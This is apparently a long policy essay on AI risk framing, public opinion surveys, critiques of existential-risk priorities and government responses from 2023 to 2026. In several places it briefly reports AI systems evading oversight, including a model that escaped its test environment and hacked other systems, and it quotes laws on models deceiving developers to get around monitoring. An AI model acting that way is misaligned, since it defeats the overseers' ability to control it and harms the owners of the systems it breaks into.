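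Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) found in *Beyond Killer Robots* that people who see AI as risky are more likely to support giving it to armies. The researchers had expected the opposite. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people for them in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Participants rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Participants also said how far they agreed with statements about AI's benefits, its risks, military force and international politics. The researchers estimated how each attitude was related to average support for the six uses, holding the other attitudes, country, age, gender and education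 constant.

| Attitude (one point higher on a seven-point scale) | Difference in support for military AI |
|---|---|
| AI brings benefits to society | +0.45 |
| Military force is sometimes justified | +0.17 |
| International rules and institutions work | +0.10 |
| AI brings risks to society | +0.10 |
| Machines should never make life-and-death decisions | −0.01 (could be zero) |

The link between perceived risk and support for military AI is small. Someone who gave the highest possible answers on risk would be about 0.6 points more favourable than an otherwise similar person who gave the lowest. But the link held even for the system that kills without human intervention, the least popular use in every country.

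Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people who think AI is dangerous may want their own army to have it because they expect enemies to use it. They also suggest that a high risk score may just mean that someone thinks AI is powerful, or knows enough about it to see both its benefits and its risks. The survey can't separate these explanations, because it measured everything at one time and had no question about what people expected other countries to do. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more were also more favourable to military AI, which gives the first explanation a little support.

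Another possible explanation is that some people choose high numbers on almost any survey question, which would create a positive link between otherwise unrelated answers. People with more confidence in international rules also showed more support for military AI, although the researchers had predicted less. The habit of choosing high numbers could have contributed to both unexpected results.

The risk questions covered unemployment and voter manipulation as well as loss of control and existential threats, so a high score doesn't mean someone fears extinction. The survey suggests that campaigners can't count on public worry to produce support for restraint, though it doesn't show that warning people about AI would make them more favourable to military AI. A government that wanted more military AI could probably present the public's worry as a reason to build it.

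### Objections to any language of security

Some critics distrust security language even when the aim is to protect humanity rather than a nation. Bostrom himself gave a reason in his 2013 paper, warning that people could exploit talk of speculative risks to justify self-serving aggression, build costly and oppressive security bureaucracies, and restrict civil liberties.

Hobson and Corry fear that a "global security elite" from the countries that are already strongest would decide what threatens humanity and what to do about it. They also point out that colonial powers once excluded whole peoples from "humanity" by classing them as savages. National-security habits such as secrecy and a sharp division between "us" and "them" took shape among rival states in the 1940s. Hobson and Corry doubt that anyone can apply these habits to the whole planet without carrying over some of the same abuses.

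Two researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, make a different complaint. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of using an alleged arms race and speculative existential risks to weaken safety standards. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later developed methods for judging the risks of nuclear power. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should measure a risk, while the public and its representatives should decide how much of it to accept. While the United States was in an arms race with the Soviet Union, he suggested that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year.

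AI has no comparable limit. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies have instead used their own definitions of terms such as "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults), which are looser than those safety engineers use. If armed forces then rush to adopt unreliable AI, enemies can exploit its faults, leaving the country weaker than if it had waited.

Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism fits people who warn of catastrophe and also want to race. In 2023, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the US Senate that AI posed extraordinarily grave threats to national security within two to three years, and that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. The criticism fits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute much less well, because the institute wants governments to stop the race. Starr's limit would also be a problem for anyone building superintelligence.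 Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century averages about 0.1% a year. If the catastrophe killed everyone, each person's annual risk would be roughly ten times Starr's limit. Khlaaf and Myers West would call that estimate speculative, but someone who believes it has a reason to demand stricter standards.

Hobson and Corry's worry about concentrated power is harder to answer, though power also becomes concentrated when governments leave AI to a few companies whose leaders nobody elected. Governments can also protect humanity from a global danger without emergency powers or global policing. They dealt with the ozone hole through ordinary laws and a fund to help poorer countries pay, although that was an unusually easy case.

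Bostrom's warning is a reason to limit any powers a government takes, but expiry dates alone are a weak limit. Congress set expiry dates for 16 sections of the Patriot Act, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Calling AI a risk instead of a threat reduces the pressure for emergency measures, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that it can make people feel permanently insecure and get them used to monitoring their own behavior. The two would like governments to eventually manage AI through ordinary politics.

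### When a national measure serves the wider aim

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effect of security language depends more on how people describe the threat and what they do about it than on whether the language is about the nation or humanity. A government that thinks AI itself is dangerous to its own people may choose well, but one that is mainly hostile to a rival and expects a great advantage from developing AI first will probably choose badly.

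One practical test of a measure is whether the government adopting it would want a rival to copy it. The United States would welcome China screening DNA orders too, so neither country loses by going first, and officials could later turn the two policies into an agreement. But the United States would be alarmed if China copied a crash programme to build superintelligence. Measures that fail this test push the rival to respond, and the response can cancel any safety they brought.

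Whether the national-security narrative helps or harms also depends on what governments keep secret. A government has to keep model weights secret, but it doesn't have to hide how a system behaved in safety tests. If it classifies everything, independent researchers can't find faults, legislators can't tell whether officials are using the country's lead in AI for safety, and a rival will probably assume the worst. An order to protect AI companies from spies could help everyone if it also guaranteed access for outside testers, but it could do harm if officials used it to keep a failed safety test from Congress.

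## The case for putting present dangers first

Many researchers and campaigners think government inaction on loss of control over AI is the right policy, or close to it. Some consider the danger too speculative to guide policy. Some think attention to it takes resources away from people AI already harms. Others think it gets too much attention because wealthy funders and AI companies promote it.

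These objections often appear together, but a person can accept one and reject the others. A statistician with no interest in who funds AI research might think nobody can estimate the risk. A campaigner might believe that AI could end humanity and still object to a small group dominating the discussion.

### Too speculative to guide policy

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI:

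1. **Count similar events.** Car insurers use records of past accidents, but nothing like extinction from AI has happened before.
2. **Calculate from a theory.** Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out how often large ones should occur. No comparable theory predicts how people will develop and govern AI.
3. **Point to a good record.** Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction. Records also can't expose someone who exaggerates tiny risks. If an otherwise perfect forecaster never gave any event less than a 1% chance, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to reveal the fault under a common scoring rule.

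Narayanan and Kapoor cite a long forecasting tournament in 2022, in which participants tried to persuade one another. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster estimate was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all these numbers, but would trust the superforecasters' more than the experts'. The case for that preference looks weaker now that superforecasters have underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts did, although predicting progress is a different task from predicting extinction.

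They also argue that in a democracy, a government that limits people's freedom owes them a reason they can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch is not enough. A ban on publishing powerful models, for example, would burden the businesses and researchers who use them. Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to act, but through policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

The disagreement among forecasters matters more for some policies than for others. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000 units, and a measure would remove a tenth of the risk. The measure is worth 120 units if the risk is 12% and 2.5 if it is 0.25%. A research programme that costs 1 unit is worthwhile at either risk level, while a halt to AI development that costs 50 is worthwhile only at the higher one. The argument from uncertainty is much stronger against a halt than against research.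 Someone who thinks the risk is below 0.1% would reject both.

In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus replied that stating probabilities lets people track who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly agree about progress, since they support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, but they object to using forecasts of extinction.

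AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of algorithms, makes a related complaint about longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, Müller and Spielkamp say that longtermists multiply a guessed probability by a practically endless number of future people, so the result outweighs any present harm. They call this false precision, and they also think it leaves out human rights, because a benefit to others, however large, doesn't cancel the violation of someone's rights.

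This is a serious objection to policies that make sense only if governments count all future generations. It only slightly weakens Shulman and Thornley's case for spending on prevention, because that spending passes an ordinary cost-benefit test even when only the benefits to Americans are counted. But their case also depends on an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, so Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism still applies.

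Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that weak evidence can push a danger up the list of priorities. Researchers have so much data about climate change that it limits the scenarios they can propose. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody can rule out the ways in which one might kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp warn that a field that looks for a single hazard capable of killing everyone "will end up writing science fiction". They would rather ask how much each danger adds to the overall risk, including indirectly.

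### Why waiting for proof may not work

A 2023 *Nature* editorial urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday prompted the philosopher Huw Price to reply to critics of this kind. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms, for example, accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse.

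Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at its booster rocket supplier warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials were scornful, the supplier's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

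The shuttle comparison supports listening to engineers about a machine they know well. It is less useful for a machine that doesn't exist yet, and Price acknowledges that expertise was much clearer in the shuttle's case. Still, nobody can learn from extinction by trial and error, so a government that insists on proof of the danger will never get it in time.

Narayanan and Kapoor put more of the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom, while Price puts more of it on people who want to set the danger aside. Price seems to have the better argument about rules that require companies to test their models, because such rules take away little freedom and the danger could be enormous. Mistakenly imposing a worldwide halt or mistakenly rejecting one could do great harm. Even where Price is right, warnings of extinction may still draw resources from work on present harms, and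 funders may still have too much influence.

The evidence has also changed since several critics wrote. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) divided AI's dangers into observable ones, such as job losses, bias and the concentration of power, and speculative ones, such as AI that improves itself or a superintelligence with harmful goals. El Louadi found no case of sustained self-improvement by AI and wrote that people had designed every major advance from 2023 to 2025, but conceded that data up to 2025 could not rule out a later acceleration.

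In July 2025, Brookings took a middle position, arguing that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks than the existential one. It still wanted officials to understand the existential risk, because protective measures would become necessary as AI approached general intelligence. It thought there was plenty of time for this, partly because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a human technician.

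By November 2026 METR had concluded that AI's help with research probably explained most of the speedup in Anthropic's progress. This is still far from AI that improves itself without people, but it removes one of Brookings' reasons for thinking there was plenty of time. Brookings' other reason for putting urgent risks first, that resources are limited, is unaffected.

The new evidence is a good answer to critics who said nobody had observed the relevant abilities, but it doesn't give Narayanan and Kapoor the probability they asked for. Even after watching a model escape from a test environment, engineers have no reliable way to calculate the chance that a later model will escape permanently and kill everyone.

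### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Critics who accept that the danger might be real can still object to making it a priority. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that governments pass only so many laws each year, and that researchers and funders also have to choose what to work on. They fear that warnings about superintelligence will distract people from surveillance, disinformation, lost jobs and military misuse of AI. They note that an asteroid could also end humanity, yet society spends relatively little on preventing a strike because other problems are more pressing. They support some research on existential risk from AI, but don't want governments to rank it with pandemics and nuclear war.

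A UK House of Lords committee similarly called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. But the committee also said that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks and noted a lack of early-warning indicators.

Richards and colleagues claim that prioritizing existential risk may harm work on known dangers, but not vice versa. If attention is limited, this can't be true in general, because an hour that a legislator spends on deepfakes is an hour not spent on loss of control. It could be true if work on present dangers also prevented the distant one. Richards and colleagues think it would, because a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had automated the whole economy or given it control of terrible weapons.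 They call these steps "checkpoints", at which people could see the danger and refuse to go further.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that a superintelligence would by definition be very good at persuasion and planning, so it might get past the checkpoints that come after its creation. Refusing to build it would be safer. But a government is unlikely to refuse unless it already takes the danger seriously, and the critics discourage governments from doing so.

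Some measures address both present harms and existential risk. Richards and colleagues agree that AI should have no place in the chain of command for nuclear weapons. Tests before release and mandatory incident reports could catch both a model that discriminates and one that evades control. The distraction objection mostly doesn't apply to these measures. Other measures require a choice between the two aims. Richards and colleagues worry that limits on publishing AI models could make AI less transparent and help monopolies. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which helps with present harms but may do nothing about existential risk.

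### Three experiments on distraction

If warnings of extinction distract the public, people who read them should become less worried about present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

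In each experiment, one group read five news headlines and their opening lines, all presenting AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

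Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how reading the headlines about existential risk affected these ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment | Change in rating | Significant after correction for many tests? |
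|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | +0.28 on a 5-point scale | Yes |
| | Third | +0.25 on a 5-point scale | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | +0.18 on a 5-point scale | Yes |
| | Third | +0.12 on a 5-point scale | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | +0.36 on a 10-point scale | No |
| | Third | +0.07 on a 10-point scale | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | −0.42 on a 10-point scale | Narrowly not |
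| | Third | +0.11 on a 10-point scale | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, though this effect was weaker when the third experiment also used a ten-point scale. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which did not recur in the larger third one. The third experiment's figures are consistent with a fall of up to about 0.2 points, so they don't rule out a slight distraction.

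In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact if they happened, which is surprising because existential harms include human extinction. This may be another case of scope insensitivity, or the ten-point scale may not have let people rate existential harms any higher.

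In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present problems. The experiments support that conclusion, at least for people who read a few headlines once. But people can stay alert to both kinds of risk without spending anything, while a finance minister who gives more money to one programme must find the money somewhere. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise, political agendas and regulators' attention.

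### Expertise, money and legislative time

The best figures on expertise come from Silva (2026), a critic of AI safety research. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. "Safety" papers covered topics such as misuse, loss of control and making capable systems behave as intended. "Ethics" papers covered harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

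| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 |
| Ethics as a share of the two together | 90% | 49% |
| Ethics as a share of all accepted papers | 4.6% | 6.0% |

Silva argues that safety has overshadowed ethics, and the third row fits that view. But the number of ethics papers almost quadrupled, and their share of all papers rose slightly. Safety researchers seem to have come largely from other parts of a growing field, though these counts can't show whether ethics would have grown faster without them. The labels are imperfect, but labelling errors can't explain a 38-fold increase in safety papers.

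Most safety researchers also haven't focused on extinction. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, deception by them, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risks. Most dealt with how models work inside, how to attack them, or how to train them to behave. The count of 28 understates the work on loss of control, because some of the other research could help prevent it and many safety researchers publish outside these conferences.

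The distraction objection is stronger when applied to what safety researchers know. About 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and only eight safety papers mentioned race. A government that staffed a new AI office entirely with safety researchers would probably have few people there who had studied how AI treats job applicants or patients. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) links the dispute over distraction to this divide between the two groups of researchers.

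Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. This large sum doesn't show that anyone else lost funding. Swoboda and colleagues point out that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive grants after extinction became a popular subject in 2023. That August, for instance, the Ford Foundation awarded $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. But these are charitable grants, and poor evidence about how governments divide their budgets.

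Swoboda and colleagues also look at legislation. In 2024 the governor of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. If he had to divide his attention between extinction and present harms, he favored present harms. One governor's choices are a small sample, though, and a vetoed bill still takes up legislators' time. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on a database of more than 1,000 AI laws and other documents, scored on how fully they cover each of 24 kinds of risk. Comparing those scores before and after 2023 would better test whether attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms, although a government can write a risk into a law without enforcing it.

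### Who promotes the warnings

Müller and Spielkamp think warnings about superintelligence suit AI companies. The companies keep their profits if AI stays under control, and profits will no longer matter if it doesn't. In the meantime, companies can fund safety research, look responsible and avoid questions about the harm their products do now. El Louadi adds that the largest companies can present themselves as the only ones able to keep AI safe, and so escape antitrust and privacy laws.

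Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, because companies in dangerous industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the risks, and frightening legislators invites regulation. One of these researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk, so the group has a side in the dispute too. Both accounts may be partly right, because a company can warn about future systems while it lobbies against rules for current ones. El Louadi's claim of immunity is too strong, however, since an American court ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search.

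Müller and Spielkamp also describe how money reaches legislators. In 2022 a fellowship programme funded by Open Philanthropy placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement is good evidence of access, but judging whether it changed the senators' priorities would require knowing what they would have done without it.

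The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that few interest groups form around existential risks because these risks seem distant and affect everyone. This gives a few donors who are willing to spend money an outsized influence on the debate. He says very rich people are free to think about the far future because near-term losses hardly affect them. He harshly criticizes the results and blames them partly on bad science fiction.

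But if Bostrom is right that almost nobody has a reason to pay for prevention, the few people who do pay will dominate the discussion even when the danger gets too little attention overall. Drezner himself proposes that other foundations fund better thinking about existential risk, so that scholars don't have to depend on billionaires.

Cremer and Kemp welcome the study of human extinction, but they object to the people and values that dominate it. The main research centres are at a few elite universities, and much of the money comes from millionaires and billionaires. Many influential texts assume that the best future would contain as many happy beings as possible, perhaps simulated on computers, a view that Cremer and Kemp think few people share. They consider it dangerous to give such a small group special influence over humanity's future.

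Their criticism still allows for government action on AI. They fault Toby Ord for recommending research on safe artificial general intelligence rather than a delay or halt in its development. They want citizens to deliberate about which risks are worth taking. A government that followed this advice might restrain AI companies more than the wealthy funders asked.

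## What governments did between 2023 and 2026

Leaders of AI companies began publicly warning governments about extinction in 2023, so each explanation can now be tested against more than three years of official decisions.

| Feature of the danger | Prediction if the feature matters | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains from prevention | Governments adopt cheap measures and leave costly restraint to others | A country accepts a large cost alone |
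| Distance in time | They do more as forecasts get shorter | They do less as forecasts get shorter |
| No precedent | They act after visible incidents | They act before anything has gone wrong |
| No enemy | They act mainly against rivals and attackers | They make rules for their own companies with no attacker in view |
| Great-power rivalry | They stop where the United States and China would both have to accept limits | Both countries accept a binding limit |

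Sceptics about existential risk would also expect governments to act after incidents, because an incident is evidence.

### A summit before any accident

The one-sentence statement on extinction appeared on 30 May 2023, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others. In October, Rishi Sunak said in a speech that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that people needn't lose sleep over it yet. The following week he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration.

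The governments at Bletchley warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They thought this harm might come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to study the risks together and to meet again, but accepted no limits on what anyone could build. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test new models.

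No AI system had caused a disaster by then, so the summit counts against the idea that governments need a precedent before they will discuss a danger. It fits the prediction about distance better. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median estimate of when machines would outperform people at all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047. But ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, may have mattered more than any forecast, because ministers could try it themselves.

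Opinion among American local officials changed quickly between 2022 and 2023. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose among both Republicans (43% to 68%) and Democrats (75% to 84%), so a different mix of parties can't explain the change. In 2022 the officials were evenly divided on whether AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be good or bad. In 2023, 55% expected it to be bad and 22% good.

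The 2023 round took place in May and June, around the time of the extinction statement, so nobody can separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the warnings. Most of the officials expected familiar harms from AI: 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 64% weaker data security. About half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. These results are now old and local officials don't negotiate treaties, but support for regulation rose by 18 points in a year without an AI disaster.

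At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU were more specific, listing a model's ability to evade human oversight or copy itself without permission among the severe risks. China, which had signed the Bletchley declaration, did not sign the Seoul statement.

### The American reversal and two new names

President Trump repealed Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which aimed to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. As *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes, he presented safeguards as a danger to that leadership, threatened to withdraw from international AI agreements and pressed allies to deregulate too.

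The third global AI summit took place in Paris in February 2025. Vice President Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". About sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government complained that the statement did too little to address national security.

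Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that its work wouldn't change, but that the new focus would protect citizens from people who wanted to use AI against the country's institutions and way of life. The government's examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all threats that come from people. But the institute continued to study loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The government seems to have continued the same work while giving the public a different reason for funding it.

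The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The department also told it to look for hidden dangers in adversaries' AI systems. This left little room for work on existential risk, which experts knew mostly from forecasts and laboratory tests.

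Even so, the administration's AI plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, on the grounds that nobody understands well how the most advanced models work, which makes them hard to use in defence and wherever lives are at stake. People who fear loss of control want much of the same research, so a government that cared only about military reliability might still fund some of it.

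All this began in early 2025, as predictions of short timelines were spreading. If the threat's distance were the main obstacle, governments should have done more that spring, but the United States did less. The repeal is weak evidence on this point because the Republicans had promised it in their 2024 election platform, before those predictions spread. The administration kept to the same course afterwards, which is stronger evidence.

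### Laws that name loss of control

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the AI race to China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Senator Marsha Blackburn led the effort to remove it because she wanted to protect children and musicians, so a concern about present harms left states able to pass laws on catastrophic ones. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

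California had by then passed a law on the most advanced models, known as SB 53. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in any of these ways:

- a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
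- a model evades the control of its developer or user

Large developers must publish their plans for managing these risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Such incidents can include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to the California law. The New York law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

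The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice from July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists loss of control as one of four such risks, along with hacking, dangerous weapons and harmful manipulation.

These laws count against the prediction that governments act only when they have an enemy. California's legislators wrote rules for companies in their own state, and an AI system that evades control has no foreign state behind it. The legislators also acted before the serious incidents of 2026. But the laws require only documents, reports and audits, and a company that meets these requirements can still go on to build a superintelligence.

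None of the state legislatures had to take a view on extinction. California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries covers harm on the scale of a chemical plant accident as well as human extinction, and officials can enforce it without deciding which is more likely. This may be why the law could pass. It also limits what the law can do, since a fine of up to $1 million cannot deter an extinction-level accident if nobody would be left to collect it.

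### After Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at hacking. Selected organisations could use it to secure their own software. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos the same month and found it was the first model able to break through the institute's small, weakly defended test network.

The American government's main responses over the summer, Trump's June order to federal agencies and the August advisory to utilities, were both about hacking. Better defences would also slow down an AI system acting on its own, so this work gives some protection against loss of control, but it doesn't make such a system less likely to attack.

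Attacks increased in the autumn of 2026. In November, CyberScoop reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The centre thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com. That was about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 reports a month. Agencies mostly responded with warnings and advice, which they could issue under existing powers.

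Some of the year's incidents were closer to loss of control, such as the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that in July the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's abilities. In September a group of national leaders issued a joint appeal for action, citing AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. The response to hackers, by contrast, included binding instructions to federal agencies.

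### A request to pause research

In early December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics behind secure communication. The agency wanted the companies to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

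In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

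If the report is right, part of the American government was willing to ask its leading companies to stop a line of AI research before the public had suffered any harm. This is surprising because the president had promised in September not to hold AI back. It also goes against the logic of a race with China, whose researchers would have been free to continue.

The response probably differed from the response to loss of control because of who was responsible for handling the problem and what evidence they had. The NSA's job includes protecting government communications, and it knows which foreign agencies would like to read them. Its mathematicians can also check whether an attack on a code works, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction that way. A less flattering explanation is that the NSA also breaks other countries' codes, so it had its own reasons to want the discoveries kept quiet.

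The request concerned what people might do with a discovery made by AI, so it was not a step to prevent loss of control. But it weakens the claim that governments can't consider a pause. They may be able to when a security agency sees the danger as its responsibility.

### Who signed in the autumn of 2026

Several companies called for slower AI development in September 2026, and Trump played down the risk. CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres then issued a warning. He said the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026).

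Five days later the leaders of Norway and Finland published an appeal with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) begins with the incidents and states that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. ("Frontier" models are the most advanced.) The signatories wanted companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI reached certain levels of ability.

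*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) describes an initiative to keep the most advanced AI models under humanity's control, an example of government leaders using a humanity narrative. Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa were among the countries that joined. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list at its launch.

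Norway also plans to make the safety of frontier AI its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). These efforts are compatible with the prediction that small countries leave global problems to others, although they appear to contradict it. Diplomacy takes little effort, and most of the companies that would have to change are in the United States or China, so even a country that wanted others to do the work of keeping it safe would have good reason to sign.

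Xi Jinping visited Washington the same month, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump had not wanted to cooperate much further, "because we're leading". He treated the American lead as a reason to do less, although Aschenbrenner had hoped it would give time for safety work.

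On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the companies promised strong internal controls, independent external auditors and board committees to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The text left open the possibility of these steps one day becoming law.

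The accord touches on loss of control. It includes protections against unintended system access, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). An example of such access would be a model breaking into other companies' computers during a test. But earlier that day Trump said he would "never stifle the growth of a technology" bigger than the industrial revolution. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

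Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" that included Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Trump put the Director of National Intelligence in charge. The director oversees the American spy agencies, which deal mainly with foreign threats. The choice fits the prediction that governments prefer to act on dangers that come from an enemy, although an intelligence chief could also investigate loss of control of AI if the president asked.

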